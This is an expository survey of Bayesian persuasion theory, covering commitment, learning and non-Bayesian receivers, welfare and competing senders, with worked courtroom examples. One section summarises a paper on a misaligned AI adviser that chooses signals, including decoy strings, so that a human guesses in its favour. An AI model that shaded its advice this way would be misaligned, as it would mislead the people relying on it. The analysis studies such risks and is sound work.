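A receiver with more than two actions can benefit when the sender is less credible. In one example, a country's leader asks the central bank for a report that will persuade a firm to invest 0, 1 or 2 units. If the bank is fully independent, the firm invests 1.5 on average and expects a profit of 1/4, the same as with no report. If the bank is independent two-thirds of the time, the leader has to commission a fully revealing report to be believed. Average investment falls to 1.33, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. If the bank is any less independent, the leader can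 do no better than providing no information, and the firm invests 1.

### Tests the judge never sees

A prosecutor who cannot falsify a report may still be able to order more tests and hide the results he dislikes. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who commits to one public test and can then run others in private. The receiver doesn't know how many private tests the sender can run.

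In the main courtroom example, the prosecutor can still win a conviction 60 percent of the time, because hiding evidence gains him nothing. His public test leaves the judge either certain of innocence, which no further evidence can change, or just willing to convict, which is all the prosecutor wants.

That changes when the judge can also convict on a lesser charge. In the earlier example, where this charge was worth 0.7 to the prosecutor, his best signal left the judge with a belief of 0.4 half the time, just enough for a lesser conviction. At that belief, he would like to run a decisive test in secret and reveal the result only if it proves guilt. The judge knows this, so when she hears nothing more, she suspects the test cleared the defendant. Her belief then drops below 0.4 and she acquits. Dai and colleagues prove that in such cases the sender falls short of his persuasion value in every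 equilibrium if the receiver is uncertain enough about how many tests he can run. If she knows the exact number, he can run that many uninformative tests and show her all of them, which proves he has hidden nothing.

Even without the lesser charge, the prosecutor isn't guaranteed to convict 60 percent of defendants. If the judge thinks he might have run any number of tests, there is also an equilibrium in which she assumes the worst about anything he hasn't proved. He then reveals the whole truth and convicts only 30 percent.

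Drug companies similarly register some clinical trials in advance with the US Food and Drug Administration, which commits them to reporting the results, but they can run others after approval without registering them. The law requires them to report those too, but enforcement is weak. Dai and colleagues cite a finding that companies and other sponsors reported only about 41 percent of 4,209 trials within the one-year limit.

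### Reputation and track records

A sender who deals with the same people repeatedly may keep to a signal because he would lose their trust if he lied. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) mentions this as a common justification for assuming commitment. Other senders fix a policy in advance for practical reasons. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2022) gives the example of an advertiser who sets up a campaign specifying which ad each type of customer will see, then leaves it running.

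In these cases the receiver may never see the rule and has to learn it from experience. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, model a receiver who learns over many rounds, while the sender is free to change his signal at any time. They assume that she has no regret in the long run, so her average payoff ends up about as high as if she had used the best fixed response to each message from the start. The sender can then get close to his persuasion value by using the same signal every round. He needs no commitment because she responds to his track record. But convergence can be slow, since with standard learning methods the guaranteed limit on his shortfall shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds. Halving that limit takes 16 times as many rounds.

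Some learners can also be exploited. In an example adapted from Lin and Chen, a market is equally likely to rise or fall each day, and an adviser sends his client a red or a green message. If she sells, she earns a tiny amount when the market falls and loses 1 when it rises. If she buys, she earns 1 when it rises and loses 1 when it falls. If she holds, she earns nothing. The adviser gains 2 if she holds in a rising market, loses 2 if she holds in a falling one, and otherwise gets 0. His persuasion value is 0, because she is willing to hold only if she thinks a rise is no more likely than a fall.

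For the first half of the game, the adviser sends the investor red before a fall and green before a rise, and she learns to sell on red and buy on green. Then he swaps the colors. On red, her small profits from selling soon disappear, but buying still has a terrible record from the first half, so she holds while the market rises. On green, buying keeps its good record almost to the end, so she keeps buying while the market falls. The adviser averages about 0.5 per round, although his persuasion value is 0.

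This works because the client judges each action by its total past payoff after that color. She would have done better if she had bought every time she saw red and held. A no-swap-regret learner, who learns to correct such mistakes, holds the sender to about his persuasion value in the long run, even if he knows exactly how she learns. The persuasion value is therefore an upper limit against these learners, but not against all learners.

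The sender faces another problem when the receiver has to estimate the signal by counting past cases, as in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025). The prosecutor's best signal leaves the judge exactly indifferent, so any error in her estimate of it can change her verdict. Suppose she has seen how 100 earlier "guilty" reports turned out, and convicts if at least half of those defendants were guilty. With the prosecutor's best signal, the true share is exactly half, so she convicts after only about 54 percent of "guilty" reports, or 32 percent of all defendants. If the prosecutor makes the report more accurate, so that 60 percent of the people it calls "guilty" really are, she convicts 49 percent of all defendants. If she has 10,000 past reports to learn from, he needs an accuracy of only 51.5 percent for her to convict 58 percent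 of defendants, but with the original signal she still convicts only about 30 percent.

Probine and colleagues prove that a sender loses less from such errors when each message leaves the receiver further from indifference, and tends to lose less when there are fewer messages to learn. In a simulation, they designed safety alerts for people who want to visit a city center but avoid the site of an incident. When people had only 100 past alerts to learn from, the best design they found relied mainly on two messages instead of four and made it clearer where to go.

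### Commitment in the laboratory

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2022), Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego tested whether people use commitment as the theory predicts. Their experiment used the simplest case, with two states and two actions. They varied the probability that the sender's announced plan was binding, and whether messages were verifiable, meaning that the sender could stay silent but could not lie.

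The theory predicts that commitment has opposite effects under the two rules. The courtroom example shows why, using the measure of information in bits from earlier. (The numbers in this table are for the judge and are not the experiment's results.)

| | No commitment | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor can lie | 0 bits, 0% convicted | 0.28 bits, 60% convicted |
| Prosecutor can only stay silent | 0.88 bits, 30% convicted | 0.28 bits, 60% convicted |

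Commitment makes the prosecutor more informative if he can lie, because the judge would otherwise learn nothing from him, but less informative if he can withhold evidence but not lie. In the second case, a prosecutor who can't commit shows proof of guilt whenever he has it, so the judge takes silence to mean innocence and always learns the truth. If he can commit, he can promise to stay silent about all guilty defendants and 3/7 of innocent ones, and to prove the innocence of the rest, so that the judge is just willing to convict when the prosecutor is silent.

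Participants responded to commitment in the predicted directions, but some responded less strongly than predicted. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* traces this to a form of "commitment blindness". Some senders revealed too much when messages were verifiable and too little when they were not, as though their plans were less binding than they were. As a result, senders conveyed different amounts of information under the two rules, where the theory predicts no difference. These results are good evidence that people roughly understand what commitment does, but they also suggest that the persuasion value can overstate what real senders achieve, even with perfect commitment.

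### Different priors

Suppose the prosecutor still thinks 30 percent of defendants are guilty, but the judge thinks only 20 percent are. Each knows what the other thinks, and they agree on how the investigation works. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, show that one party's posterior then determines the other's, whatever the signal. With two states, the rule is simplest in odds, the probability of guilt divided by the probability of innocence:

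$$\text{judge's posterior odds}=\text{prosecutor's posterior odds}\times\frac{\text{judge's prior odds}}{\text{prosecutor's prior odds}} .$$

The last fraction is $\tfrac{1/4}{3/7}=\tfrac{7}{12}$. The judge convicts when her odds of guilt are 1, and the prosecutor's odds are then 12/7, which is a belief in guilt of 12/19. His beliefs must average to his prior of 0.3, so he expects to convince her in $0.3\div\tfrac{12}{19}=47.5$ percent of cases. The judge expects to convict in only 40 percent.

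| Judge's prior | Innocent defendants reported "guilty" | Convictions the prosecutor expects | Convictions the judge expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 47.5% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 76.7% | 80% |

Anyone measuring the prosecutor's power therefore has to decide whose probabilities to use. Alonso and Câmara show that disagreement gives the sender no new ways to persuade, and that a sender with a different prior behaves like one who shares the receiver's prior but has different payoffs. Here convicting a guilty defendant counts for $0.3/0.2=1.5$ and convicting an innocent one for $0.7/0.8=0.875$. At the judge's prior, the earlier formula for the triangle gives $0.2\times(1.5+0.875)=0.475$ again. Disagreement changes the sender's goal but not the outcome set, so it does not affect comparisons based on set inclusion. Averages over goals can also use a single prior,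 provided the distribution of goals accounts for the change in payoffs.

Disagreement about probabilities can also make persuasion worthwhile for a sender who would otherwise gain nothing from it. In one of Alonso and Câmara's examples, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2. The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects. If they agreed about the probabilities, no test could raise his average effort. But the politician thinks the three benefits have probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, while the bureaucrat thinks they are 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. Without a test, the bureaucrat expects a benefit of 1.7, so that is his effort. The politician's best test reveals only whether the benefit is exactly 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5, and if it isn't, his effort rises to 1.83. The politician thinks the second result has a 90 percent chance,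 so she expects his effort to average 1.8. The bureaucrat gives it a 60 percent chance, so he still expects an average of 1.7.

Alonso and Câmara prove that opportunities like this exist for almost every pair of priors when there are at least three states, the receiver's action equals his expectation, and the sender always cares which action he takes. But I shouldn't count the politician's extra 0.1 as power unless I know that her probabilities are right.

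### Too few messages

The prosecutor needs only two messages for the judge, but other senders may need more messages than they have available. In Aybas and Turkel's advertising example, a product is a poor match for 65 percent of customers, a weak match for 10 percent and a strong match for 25 percent. The advertiser wants customers to click or buy. They click if they are at least two-thirds sure the match is weak, and buy if they are at least two-thirds sure it is strong. With three ads, 52.5 percent of customers click or buy. With two, the advertiser does best to aim only for purchases, and about 37 percent of customers respond.

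Aybas and Turkel extend the concave closure to a sender with a limited number of messages by averaging at most as many points on the graph as there are messages. They prove that if the sender's payoffs are never negative, the $k$th message adds at most $2/k$ of what he can get with $k$ messages. The tenth message, for example, adds at most a fifth of what he can get with ten.

Each of the first few messages available to a sender can add more value than the one before. Suppose three products are equally likely to be the right one for a customer, who buys a product only if he is at least 90 percent sure of it. If the seller has only one possible message, he never buys. With two, she can sell to him at most 37 percent of the time. With three, she can always make a sale by telling him which product is right. The second message therefore raises the highest achievable chance of a sale by 37 percentage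 points, and the third raises it by another 63.

### Computing the persuasion value

The linear program for the best signal has one variable for each pair of a state and an action, and the number of states can grow very quickly. If an adviser recommends one of 20 stocks, each of which can be one of three types, there are $3^{20}$ (about 3.5 billion) states and the program has about 70 billion variables.

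Dughmi and Xu illustrate the problem with two stocks. Each is equally likely to have low, moderate or high short-term returns, and only a moderate stock does well in the long term. The client cares about short-term returns and the adviser about long-term ones. If the adviser reveals everything or nothing, the client picks a moderate stock a third of the time. If he recommends the moderate stock when there is exactly one, and otherwise picks at random, she follows his advice and gets a moderate stock 5/9 of the time. He can't do better, because neither stock is moderate the other 4/9 of the time.

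For larger problems, the difficulty depends on what is known about the stocks:

- If their types are independent and follow the same probabilities, Dughmi and Xu give an efficient method that finds the best signal exactly.
- If they are independent but follow different probabilities, calculating the sender's best payoff exactly is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to certain very difficult puzzles, and computer scientists know no efficient way to do that.
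- If the probabilities can take any form and a computer can only draw sample cases from them, an efficient method can get within any chosen error $\epsilon$ of the best payoff. However, it may recommend actions that are worse for the receiver than her best one, by up to $\epsilon$.

The error in the last case can greatly change the outcome. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the method could recommend conviction whenever the judge's belief is at least 0.45 and predict a conviction rate of 67 percent, but a judge who insisted on her best action would ignore that recommendation and acquit everyone. Dughmi and Xu prove that no efficient method that relies only on samples can avoid this trade-off in general.

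A measure based on the persuasion value would therefore have to be approximate in many realistic settings, and it could not reliably rank two senders whose scores differ by less than the approximation error. Averaging over goals requires repeating the calculation for each goal. The hardness result applies to exact answers in the worst case, so it does not rule out good estimates for particular problems.

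The sender may also be unable to find the best signal, in which case the persuasion value, like POWER, overstates what he can do. Sometimes a simple signal still does well. Dughmi and Xu show that when the stocks follow the same probabilities and payoffs are never negative, an adviser who labels each stock "high" or "low" without looking at the others gets at least 63 percent of the best possible payoff.

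## Receivers who do not follow Bayes' rule

The 60 percent limit on the prosecutor's conviction rate depends on Bayes plausibility, which keeps the judge's average belief in guilt at the prior of 0.3. If the judge misreads the evidence, her average belief can rise above 0.3, and the limit rises with it.

### Nine copies of one report

People often treat several sources as independent when they all draw on the same one. Economists call this correlation neglect, and Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (2022), work out what a sender can do with it. Suppose the prosecutor runs one forensic test that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 10 out of 11 innocent ones. That result is 1.1 times as likely if the defendant is guilty, so it should raise the judge's belief only from 0.30 to 0.32. The prosecutor then has nine experts write up the same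 result. The judge knows how reliable each write-up is, but she thinks the experts ran nine separate tests. She multiplies her prior odds of guilt by 1.1 nine times:

$$\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times 1.1^{9}\approx 1.01 .$$

The odds are now just better than even, so she convicts. Of every 100 defendants, she convicts all 30 who are guilty and about 64 of the 70 who are innocent. Her belief in guilt averages 0.47 across all defendants, well above the prior of 0.3.

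With $m$ copies, the best test reports "guilty" for a share $(3/7)^{1/m}$ of innocent defendants. This share rises with $m$, so each copy is weaker evidence of guilt.

| Copies | How much likelier each is under guilt | Innocent defendants reported "guilty" | Defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 times | 43% | 60% |
| 2 | 1.53 times | 65% | 76% |
| 9 | 1.10 times | 91% | 94% |
| 100 | 1.01 times | 99% | 99% |

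### Full manipulation

A prosecutor who wants everyone convicted needs only copies of the same report. Copies are less useful to someone who wants the judge to reach wrong verdicts, because a report that points to guilt has to come up more often for guilty defendants than for innocent ones. Someone with that aim needs reports that disagree with one another in a planned way.

In an example adapted from Levy and colleagues, guilt and innocence are equally likely. The judge convicts if she is at least two-thirds sure of guilt, acquits if she is at least two-thirds sure of innocence, and otherwise orders a retrial. With a single report, the sender can make her reach the wrong verdict at most a third of the time.

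The sender now has three reports. When the defendant is guilty, he makes all three reports "guilty" half of the time and only one "guilty" the other half. He does the reverse when the defendant is innocent. Each report is right two-thirds of the time, as the judge believes, but she wrongly treats the three as independent. When she sees two reports of innocence and one of guilt, she therefore concludes that the defendant is innocent with probability two-thirds and acquits. Overall, she is wrong half of the time, while someone who knew how the sender had coordinated the reports could infer the truth from them in every case.

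With ten reports that are each right 60 percent of the time, the judge is wrong two-thirds of the time. With 10,000 reports that are each right 51 percent of the time, the same construction makes her wrong about 98 percent of the time. A split of 5,009 to 4,991 is enough to make her two-thirds sure. The sender can produce such a split favoring the wrong conclusion in almost every case, without changing any report's accuracy.

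Levy and colleagues prove a general result. The sender can choose a separate target belief for each state, and as the number of reports grows, the probability that the receiver ends up arbitrarily close to the target approaches 1. The proof assumes that:

- there are finitely many states, and both parties start with the same prior, which rules none of them out;
- the sender commits to how the reports depend on the state and on one another;
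- the receiver knows how accurate each report is, but treats all of them as independent once the state is given;
- the sender can use as many reports as he likes.

If the sender can bring the receiver arbitrarily close to any belief, he can also get arbitrarily close to the best payoff he could have by choosing both her belief and her action from among those she finds best at that belief. This requires some continuity, and can fail if, for instance, he wants an action that she would take only at a belief of exactly 0.5, since he can get her close to that belief but not necessarily to it.

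For the original judge, the set of possible outcomes then grows from a triangle until it almost fills the rectangle available to someone who dictates verdicts. The average gain over all goals rises from 0.125 toward 0.25. A sender who wants to convict only innocent people gains nothing from a Bayesian judge but can get nearly everything he wants from this one.

Levy and colleagues describe their analysis as a worst case. A judge who suspected some overlap between the experts might be harder to fool, but their result does not cover that case.

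A receiver who neglects a connection between facts, rather than between reports, can also hurt the sender. In *Changing Simplistic Worldviews*, Senkov and Kerman (2024) describe a consultant who wants a company to build only sustainable factories, while the company wants only profitable ones. Sustainable projects are more likely than others to be profitable in this example. If the company overlooks this, it sees less reason to follow a recommendation based on sustainability. The consultant then has to make her advice more informative about profit, and the probability that she gets the decision she wants falls from 0.95 to 0.907.

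### When the concave closure still works

De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, ask which errors leave the usual method intact. Their answer covers any rule under which the receiver's belief depends only on the prior and on the belief that Bayes' rule would have given her. If $\nu$ is the correct posterior, she holds some distorted belief $D(\nu)$. For a sender who cares only about her action, the payoff curve becomes

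$$\check v(\nu)=\hat v\big(D(\nu)\big),$$

and the persuasion value is the height of this curve's concave closure at the prior. The correct posteriors still average to the prior, so the rest of the argument goes through as before.

Correlation neglect does not fit this description. After one write-up of the weak forensic test, the judge's belief matches the correct posterior of 0.32. After nine write-ups, the correct posterior is still 0.32, but her belief is 0.50.

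Many other errors do fit. One is conservatism, in which the receiver moves only part of the way from her prior to the correct posterior. Another is a rule that David Grether proposed in 1980, which for two states is

$$\text{posterior odds}=(\text{prior odds})^{\alpha}\times(\text{likelihood ratio})^{\beta}.$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is under guilt than under innocence. Under Bayes' rule, the weight on the prior, $\alpha$, and the weight on the likelihood ratio, $\beta$, both equal 1. A receiver with $\alpha$ below 1 gives too little weight to the prior, which is called base-rate neglect. A receiver with $\beta$ above 1 reads too much into the evidence. De Clippel and Zhang also cover receivers who start from a different prior and some who believe what they want to be true.

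The table applies their method to the judge, with a prior of 0.3 and a single report. (These are worked examples, not published results.)

| How the judge updates | Correct posterior needed for a conviction | Defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.50 | 60% |
| Moves halfway to the correct posterior | 0.70 | 43% |
| Reads too much into evidence ($\beta=2$) | 0.40 | 76% |
| Neglects the base rate ($\alpha=\tfrac12$) | 0.40 | 76% |

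The judge who moves halfway is harder to persuade because her beliefs still average 0.3 but spread less. If she moved less than two-sevenths of the way, even proof of guilt would not raise her belief to 0.5, so no single report could lead her to convict. The judge who neglects the base rate raises her belief in guilt from 0.30 to 0.40 even when a report reveals nothing.

De Clippel and Zhang prove that no ranking of these rules by how well they protect the receiver holds for every set of payoffs. The result applies to any two rules that never turn two different correct posteriors into the same belief. For example, suppose the judge convicts on a lesser charge when her belief is at least 0.4 but below 0.8, and the sender wants the guilty convicted on that charge and the innocent acquitted. He can reveal the truth to the judge who moves halfway. Proof of guilt moves her belief to 0.65 and proof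 of innocence moves it to 0.15, so he always gets the verdict he wants. A Bayesian judge would respond to proof of guilt by convicting on the full charge. To keep her belief just below 0.8, he has to mix some innocent defendants in with the guilty, so he gets the verdict he wants only about 92.5 percent of the time.

The method also works if the sender knows only how likely the receiver is to use each updating rule. A measure of influence could therefore cover a population whose members use different rules, if someone has estimated how common each rule is.

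### Messages sent in sequence

A Bayesian receiver reaches the same final belief whether evidence arrives all at once or in stages. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) and *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2026) study receivers who distort each new belief and then use it as the starting point for the next. According to Azrieli and Das, two other recent papers show that no sender gains from staging evidence when the updating rule is divisible, meaning that splitting up a body of evidence never changes the receiver's final belief.

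The judge who reads too much into evidence has a divisible rule, so persuading her in stages is no easier. The rule of the judge who neglects the base rate is not divisible, because each new report makes her discount her earlier conclusions. Three uninformative reports would raise her belief in guilt from 0.30 to 0.40, 0.45 and 0.47. A slightly informative report would then be enough to persuade her to convict, and the prosecutor could win convictions against 96 percent of defendants instead of 76 percent.

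Staging also works against cautious receivers. Azrieli and Das consider a judge with a prior of 0.25 who moves only halfway to the correct posterior. With one report, the prosecutor wins a third of cases, compared with half against a Bayesian judge. But proof of innocence only lowers this judge's belief in guilt to 0.125, so the prosecutor can keep testing people he has cleared. If each new test has a small chance of wrongly reporting "guilty", repeated errors will eventually push the judge's belief about some of them over the threshold for conviction, which raises the prosecutor's success rate above a third. Azrieli and Das show that this rate cannot exceed 62.5 percent, but they do not establish whether it can pass the 50 percent he would get from a Bayesian judge.

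In another of their examples, the sender does beat the Bayesian value. His payoff is the receiver's belief that the state is 1, which starts at 0.5. With a Bayesian receiver, he gets 0.5 on average whatever he does. With the receiver who moves halfway, he reveals the state. If it is 0, he stops, leaving her belief at 0.25. If it is 1, he keeps proving it until she is nearly certain. Across the two states, her belief averages almost 0.625, and a more elaborate plan gets 0.635. But he can't get above 0.75, because when the state is 0, no sequence of messages can raise her expected belief above its starting point. A receiver who is too cautious about each message is therefore still much better protected than one who treats copies as independent.

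### Explaining facts the receiver already knows

A persuader may offer only a new interpretation of evidence everyone has already seen. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, assume that the listener adopts whichever explanation makes the known facts most likely, given her prior. In their main example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor who thinks the chance of success was the same throughout, and who began with no idea what it was, gives the sixth company a 57 percent chance. The persuader suggests that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies are relevant, which would raise her estimate to 80 percent. She accepts his explanation because it gives the entrepreneur's record a probability of 8.3 percent, compared with 1.7 percent under hers, even if hers was true.

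The prior still gives her some protection, because an explanation that fits the facts very well cannot move her far from it. Nobody can convince a basketball fan that one successful free throw reveals the next LeBron James, since free throws are common and players like James are not. For the judge, let the fit of an explanation be the probability it gives to the evidence. Then

$$\text{belief in guilt}=\frac{0.3\times P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{guilty})}{\text{fit}}\le\frac{0.3}{\text{fit}} .$$

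An explanation that leads to a conviction can therefore have a fit of at most 0.6. Under the best-fitting one, the evidence was certain to appear if the defendant was guilty and had a 3/7 chance of appearing if he was innocent. The prosecutor's best signal has the same probabilities, but those had to be true, whereas an explanation only has to fit the evidence better than the judge's own. That is usually easy. If the evidence consists of five details that she considers independent, each with a probability of 1/2, her explanation has a fit of only 1/32. A judge willing to consider any explanation could be persuaded to convict in every such case, and her belief in the defendant's guilt would no longer average 0.3.

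This result depends on a very trusting listener. She never thinks of explanations herself, does not discount those from biased experts, and ignores that the persuader chose his explanation after seeing the evidence. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results still hold if she demands a better fit from persuaders with more to gain. Competition changes the results more, because it pushes persuaders toward explanations that fit the evidence extremely well. Such explanations leave the listener close to her prior and can cancel out the effect of the evidence entirely.

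*The perils of a coherent narrative* (Ispano, 2022) assumes a stricter listener. The persuader explains the news before it arrives, and she accepts his explanation only if it predicts the true frequency of each piece of news. This restores Bayes plausibility and the 60 percent limit, but the evidence can still be uninformative. Suppose a test turns red for 60 percent of defendants, regardless of guilt. The prosecutor says that it turns red for every guilty defendant and 3/7 of innocent ones. This correctly predicts red 60 percent of the time, so the judge accepts it and convicts whenever the test is red.

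A persuader who chooses which variables the listener sees can also mislead a listener who checks explanations against all the data. In *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026), a business school wants an employee to believe that an MBA raises pay. Suppose it doesn't, and the two are correlated only because ability and social skills lead to both. The school draws attention to a third variable, work experience. Experience is unrelated to having an MBA in general, but the two are correlated among people with the same pay. With only these three variables, the one causal story that fits is that experience and the MBA both affect pay. The employee wrongly accepts this story, even though her data are accurate and she has ruled out every alternative she could construct.

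Her employer would find it much harder to correct her. If he tells her about ability, she sees that MBAs and pay are still correlated among equally able people, so she keeps her belief unless he discloses every common cause. Burkovskaya and Starkov prove that disclosing one or two well-chosen variables is often enough to establish a causal link, whereas removing a link requires disclosing all of its common causes. A sender cannot convince a receiver this careful that a real causal link runs backward.

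### Which rule people follow

Experiments have found several of these errors. Levy and colleagues cite three laboratory studies that found correlation neglect, and de Clippel and Zhang cite research showing that real judges neglect base rates. Azrieli and Das cite a large literature in which people change their beliefs too little in response to new information, and an experiment in which the order of the evidence changed people's conclusions. Burkovskaya and Starkov report a 2026 experiment by Aina and Schneider in which many people relied only on the explanation that fitted best.

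Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, come closest to testing an updating rule on real verdicts. They used 56,623 cases from 446 sessions of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose records run from 1674 to 1913. They had a language model rate the strength of the evidence in each case, then estimated for each session the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in Grether's rule, and the belief needed to convict, that best matched the verdicts.

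Cheng and colleagues fitted no other rule to these verdicts, so the study does not show that Grether's rule describes people better than Bayes' rule or correlation neglect does. They compared two ways of getting language models to imitate the court. In ten of the sessions, five of seven models matched more verdicts when given the fitted numbers than when given a description of a judge with similar tendencies. The largest improvement was from 71 to 80 percent, and the other two models did slightly worse with the numbers. The fitted numbers therefore seem to contain useful information about how each court decided, but they had an advantage because Cheng and colleagues had estimated them from verdicts in the same sessions.

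The evidence therefore doesn't single out one rule, and the choice of rule greatly changes the result. With the same prior, a prosecutor can get 43 percent of defendants convicted if the judge is cautious and hears one report, and 94 percent if she mistakes nine copies of one report for nine separate tests. The Bayesian value of 60 percent is not an upper limit on influence over real people, and anyone measuring that influence has to state how they assume people learn.

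## What persuasion does to the receiver's welfare

With no investigation, the judge is right 70 percent of the time. The prosecutor's best signal leaves this unchanged, while the reformer, who shares the judge's aims, raises it to 100 percent. Both senders have a positive persuasion gain, but only the reformer makes the judge better off, so the gain alone does not show whether a sender's influence helps or harms the receiver.

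### What the judge gets out of it

A receiver's welfare is her expected payoff, which for this judge is the share of verdicts she gets right. If $x$ and $y$ are again the probabilities of a rightful and a wrongful conviction, this share is $0.7+x-y$. Obedience requires $y\le x$, so the share never falls below 0.7. Similarly, any receiver who follows Bayes' rule and knows the signal has an expected payoff at least as high as if she acted on her prior, because she could always ignore the message.

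| Sender | Persuasion gain | Judge's correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | 0.60 | 70% |
| Reformer | 0.30 | 100% |
| Defense lawyer | 0 | 70% |
| Prosecutor with nine copies of one report | 0.94 | 36% |

The protection fails in the last row because the judge there mistakes the copies for independent tests. The protection also applies only to the receiver's own decision, so private messages to three judges could still make the panel's verdict less accurate.

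Suppose again that senders' payoffs from convicting guilty and innocent defendants are uniform between −1 and 1. A quarter of senders want the guilty convicted and the innocent acquitted, and they tell the judge everything. The others leave her accuracy at 70 percent. On average, her accuracy rises by 7.5 percentage points and the sender's payoff rises by 0.125.

Whether the prosecutor harms the judge depends on what would have happened without him. His investigation leaves her decisions as accurate as they would be with no investigation, but 30 percentage points less accurate than they would be with an honest one.

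Similarly, the car buyer gains nothing from the inspection that is best for the seller, because a pass leaves him only just willing to buy. Her first inspection was worth 0.18 to him. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a firm that designs the product trial that is best for itself takes all the consumer surplus, which is everything the customer would have gained from the purchase.

A receiver can get more information by being harder to persuade. If the judge could bind herself to convict only when she is at least 90 percent sure of guilt, the prosecutor would have to run a more informative investigation, and 97 percent of her verdicts would be correct. If she could bind herself to acquit unless she was certain of guilt, he would reveal everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a threat like this can always produce full disclosure when there is one action the sender likes least in every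 state. They also find that bringing the two parties' preferences closer can make the sender's best signal either more or less informative.

### An AI adviser that prefers one answer

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies how much a person can learn from a misaligned AI adviser, one whose aims differ from hers. The truth is a string of $n$ bits. The AI commits to a signal and sees the whole string, and the human then guesses every bit. She scores a point for each bit she gets right, and the AI scores a point for each bit she guesses to be 1, whatever its true value. With a single bit, this is the prosecutor and judge example again, with 1 standing for guilt.

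Let $p_i$ be the prior probability that bit $i$ is 1. Without advice, the human guesses the likelier value of each bit and expects to score $R_0=\sum_i\max(p_i,1-p_i)$, which is at least $n/2$. Let $R_{\max}$ be the most she can score under any signal that is optimal for the AI. Yachbes and Tardos prove that

$$R_{\max}\;\le\;\frac{n+R_0}{2}\;\le\;\frac32\,R_0 .$$

The proof is short.

1. A bit that is really 1 gives the human and the AI at most two points between them. A bit that is really 0 gives them one point, which goes to the AI if she guesses 1 and to her if she guesses 0. Their combined expected score is therefore at most $n+\sum_i p_i$.
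2. The AI can always show the human two strings, the true one and a decoy drawn at random from the prior, without revealing which is which. She considers them equally likely. Wherever at least one string has a 1, she thinks 1 at least as likely as 0, and she guesses 1 because ties go to the AI. For bit $i$ this happens with probability $1-(1-p_i)^2=2p_i-p_i^2$. An optimal signal must give the AI at least the sum of these probabilities.
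3. Subtracting the AI's minimum from the combined maximum leaves the human with at most $\sum_i(1-p_i+p_i^2)$. Each term is at most $\tfrac12\big(1+\max(p_i,1-p_i)\big)$, which gives the first inequality. The second follows because $n\le 2R_0$.

This result limits how much the human can benefit, although the word "guarantees" appears in the paper's title. She is guaranteed only $R_0$, which she could get with no adviser.

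If the bits are independent, $R_0$ is also the most she can get. The AI can treat each bit as a separate trial and mix in just enough 0s with the 1s to leave her indifferent, as the prosecutor does with innocent defendants. Now suppose the bits are nearly independent, with every string at least $1-\eta$ times as likely as it would be if the bits were independent with the same $p_i$. Her gain is then at most $\eta n$, so with ten bits and $\eta=0.05$, advice can improve her score by at most half a bit.

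She can gain more when the bits are correlated, because a message that makes her willing to guess 1 for one bit may also reveal the value of another. Yachbes and Tardos give an example with six bits in which she scores 3.1 on her own and up to 3.9 under a signal that is optimal for the AI. One message in that signal leaves her certain of the first four bits. The ratio is 39/31, or about 1.26, so the best possible general bound lies between that and 1.5.

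The AI scores 5 in this example, and it would also score 5 by saying nothing, because five of the six bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the human breaks those ties in the AI's favor. Its persuasion gain is therefore zero. The human gets her extra 0.8 only if the AI picks the signal that is best for her from several that are equally good for it. A receiver can thus gain from persuasion when the sender does not, the reverse of what happens with the prosecutor.

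### When rival senders reveal more

Courts usually hear evidence from more than just the prosecutor. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, let several senders choose signals at the same time and let each signal depend in any way on the others. They prove that, with at least two senders, an equilibrium can produce a belief only if every sender's payoff curve touches its concave closure there. At any other belief, some sender would gain by revealing more.

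The prosecutor's curve touches its closure at a belief of 0 and from 0.5 upward. The curve for a defense lawyer who wants acquittals touches its closure at every belief below 0.5 and at 1. Both curves touch their closures only at 0 and 1, so the judge learns the truth and gets every verdict right. If the prosecutor reported some innocent defendants as "guilty", the defense lawyer would order another test to identify them. The judge therefore does as well with two senders who don't care about the truth as with the reformer.

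A second prosecutor would not necessarily help the judge. Neither prosecutor gains by revealing more once the judge's belief is 0 or 0.5, so the signal that convicts 60 percent of defendants is still an equilibrium. Full revelation is another, because neither prosecutor can undo what the other has revealed, but both prefer the first. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that full revelation is the only equilibrium if some group of senders has exactly opposed interests and, for every pair of states, at least one sender in that group has a payoff that is not linear in the receiver's belief when only those two states are possible.

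*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) shows that competition can also reduce information. Two companies each sell a drug that has a 20 percent chance of working well for each patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well. Each company can let patients find out whether its drug works for them, or reveal nothing.

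| | Rival reveals nothing | Rival reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Company reveals nothing | 25% | 40% |
| Company reveals the truth | 20% | 34% |

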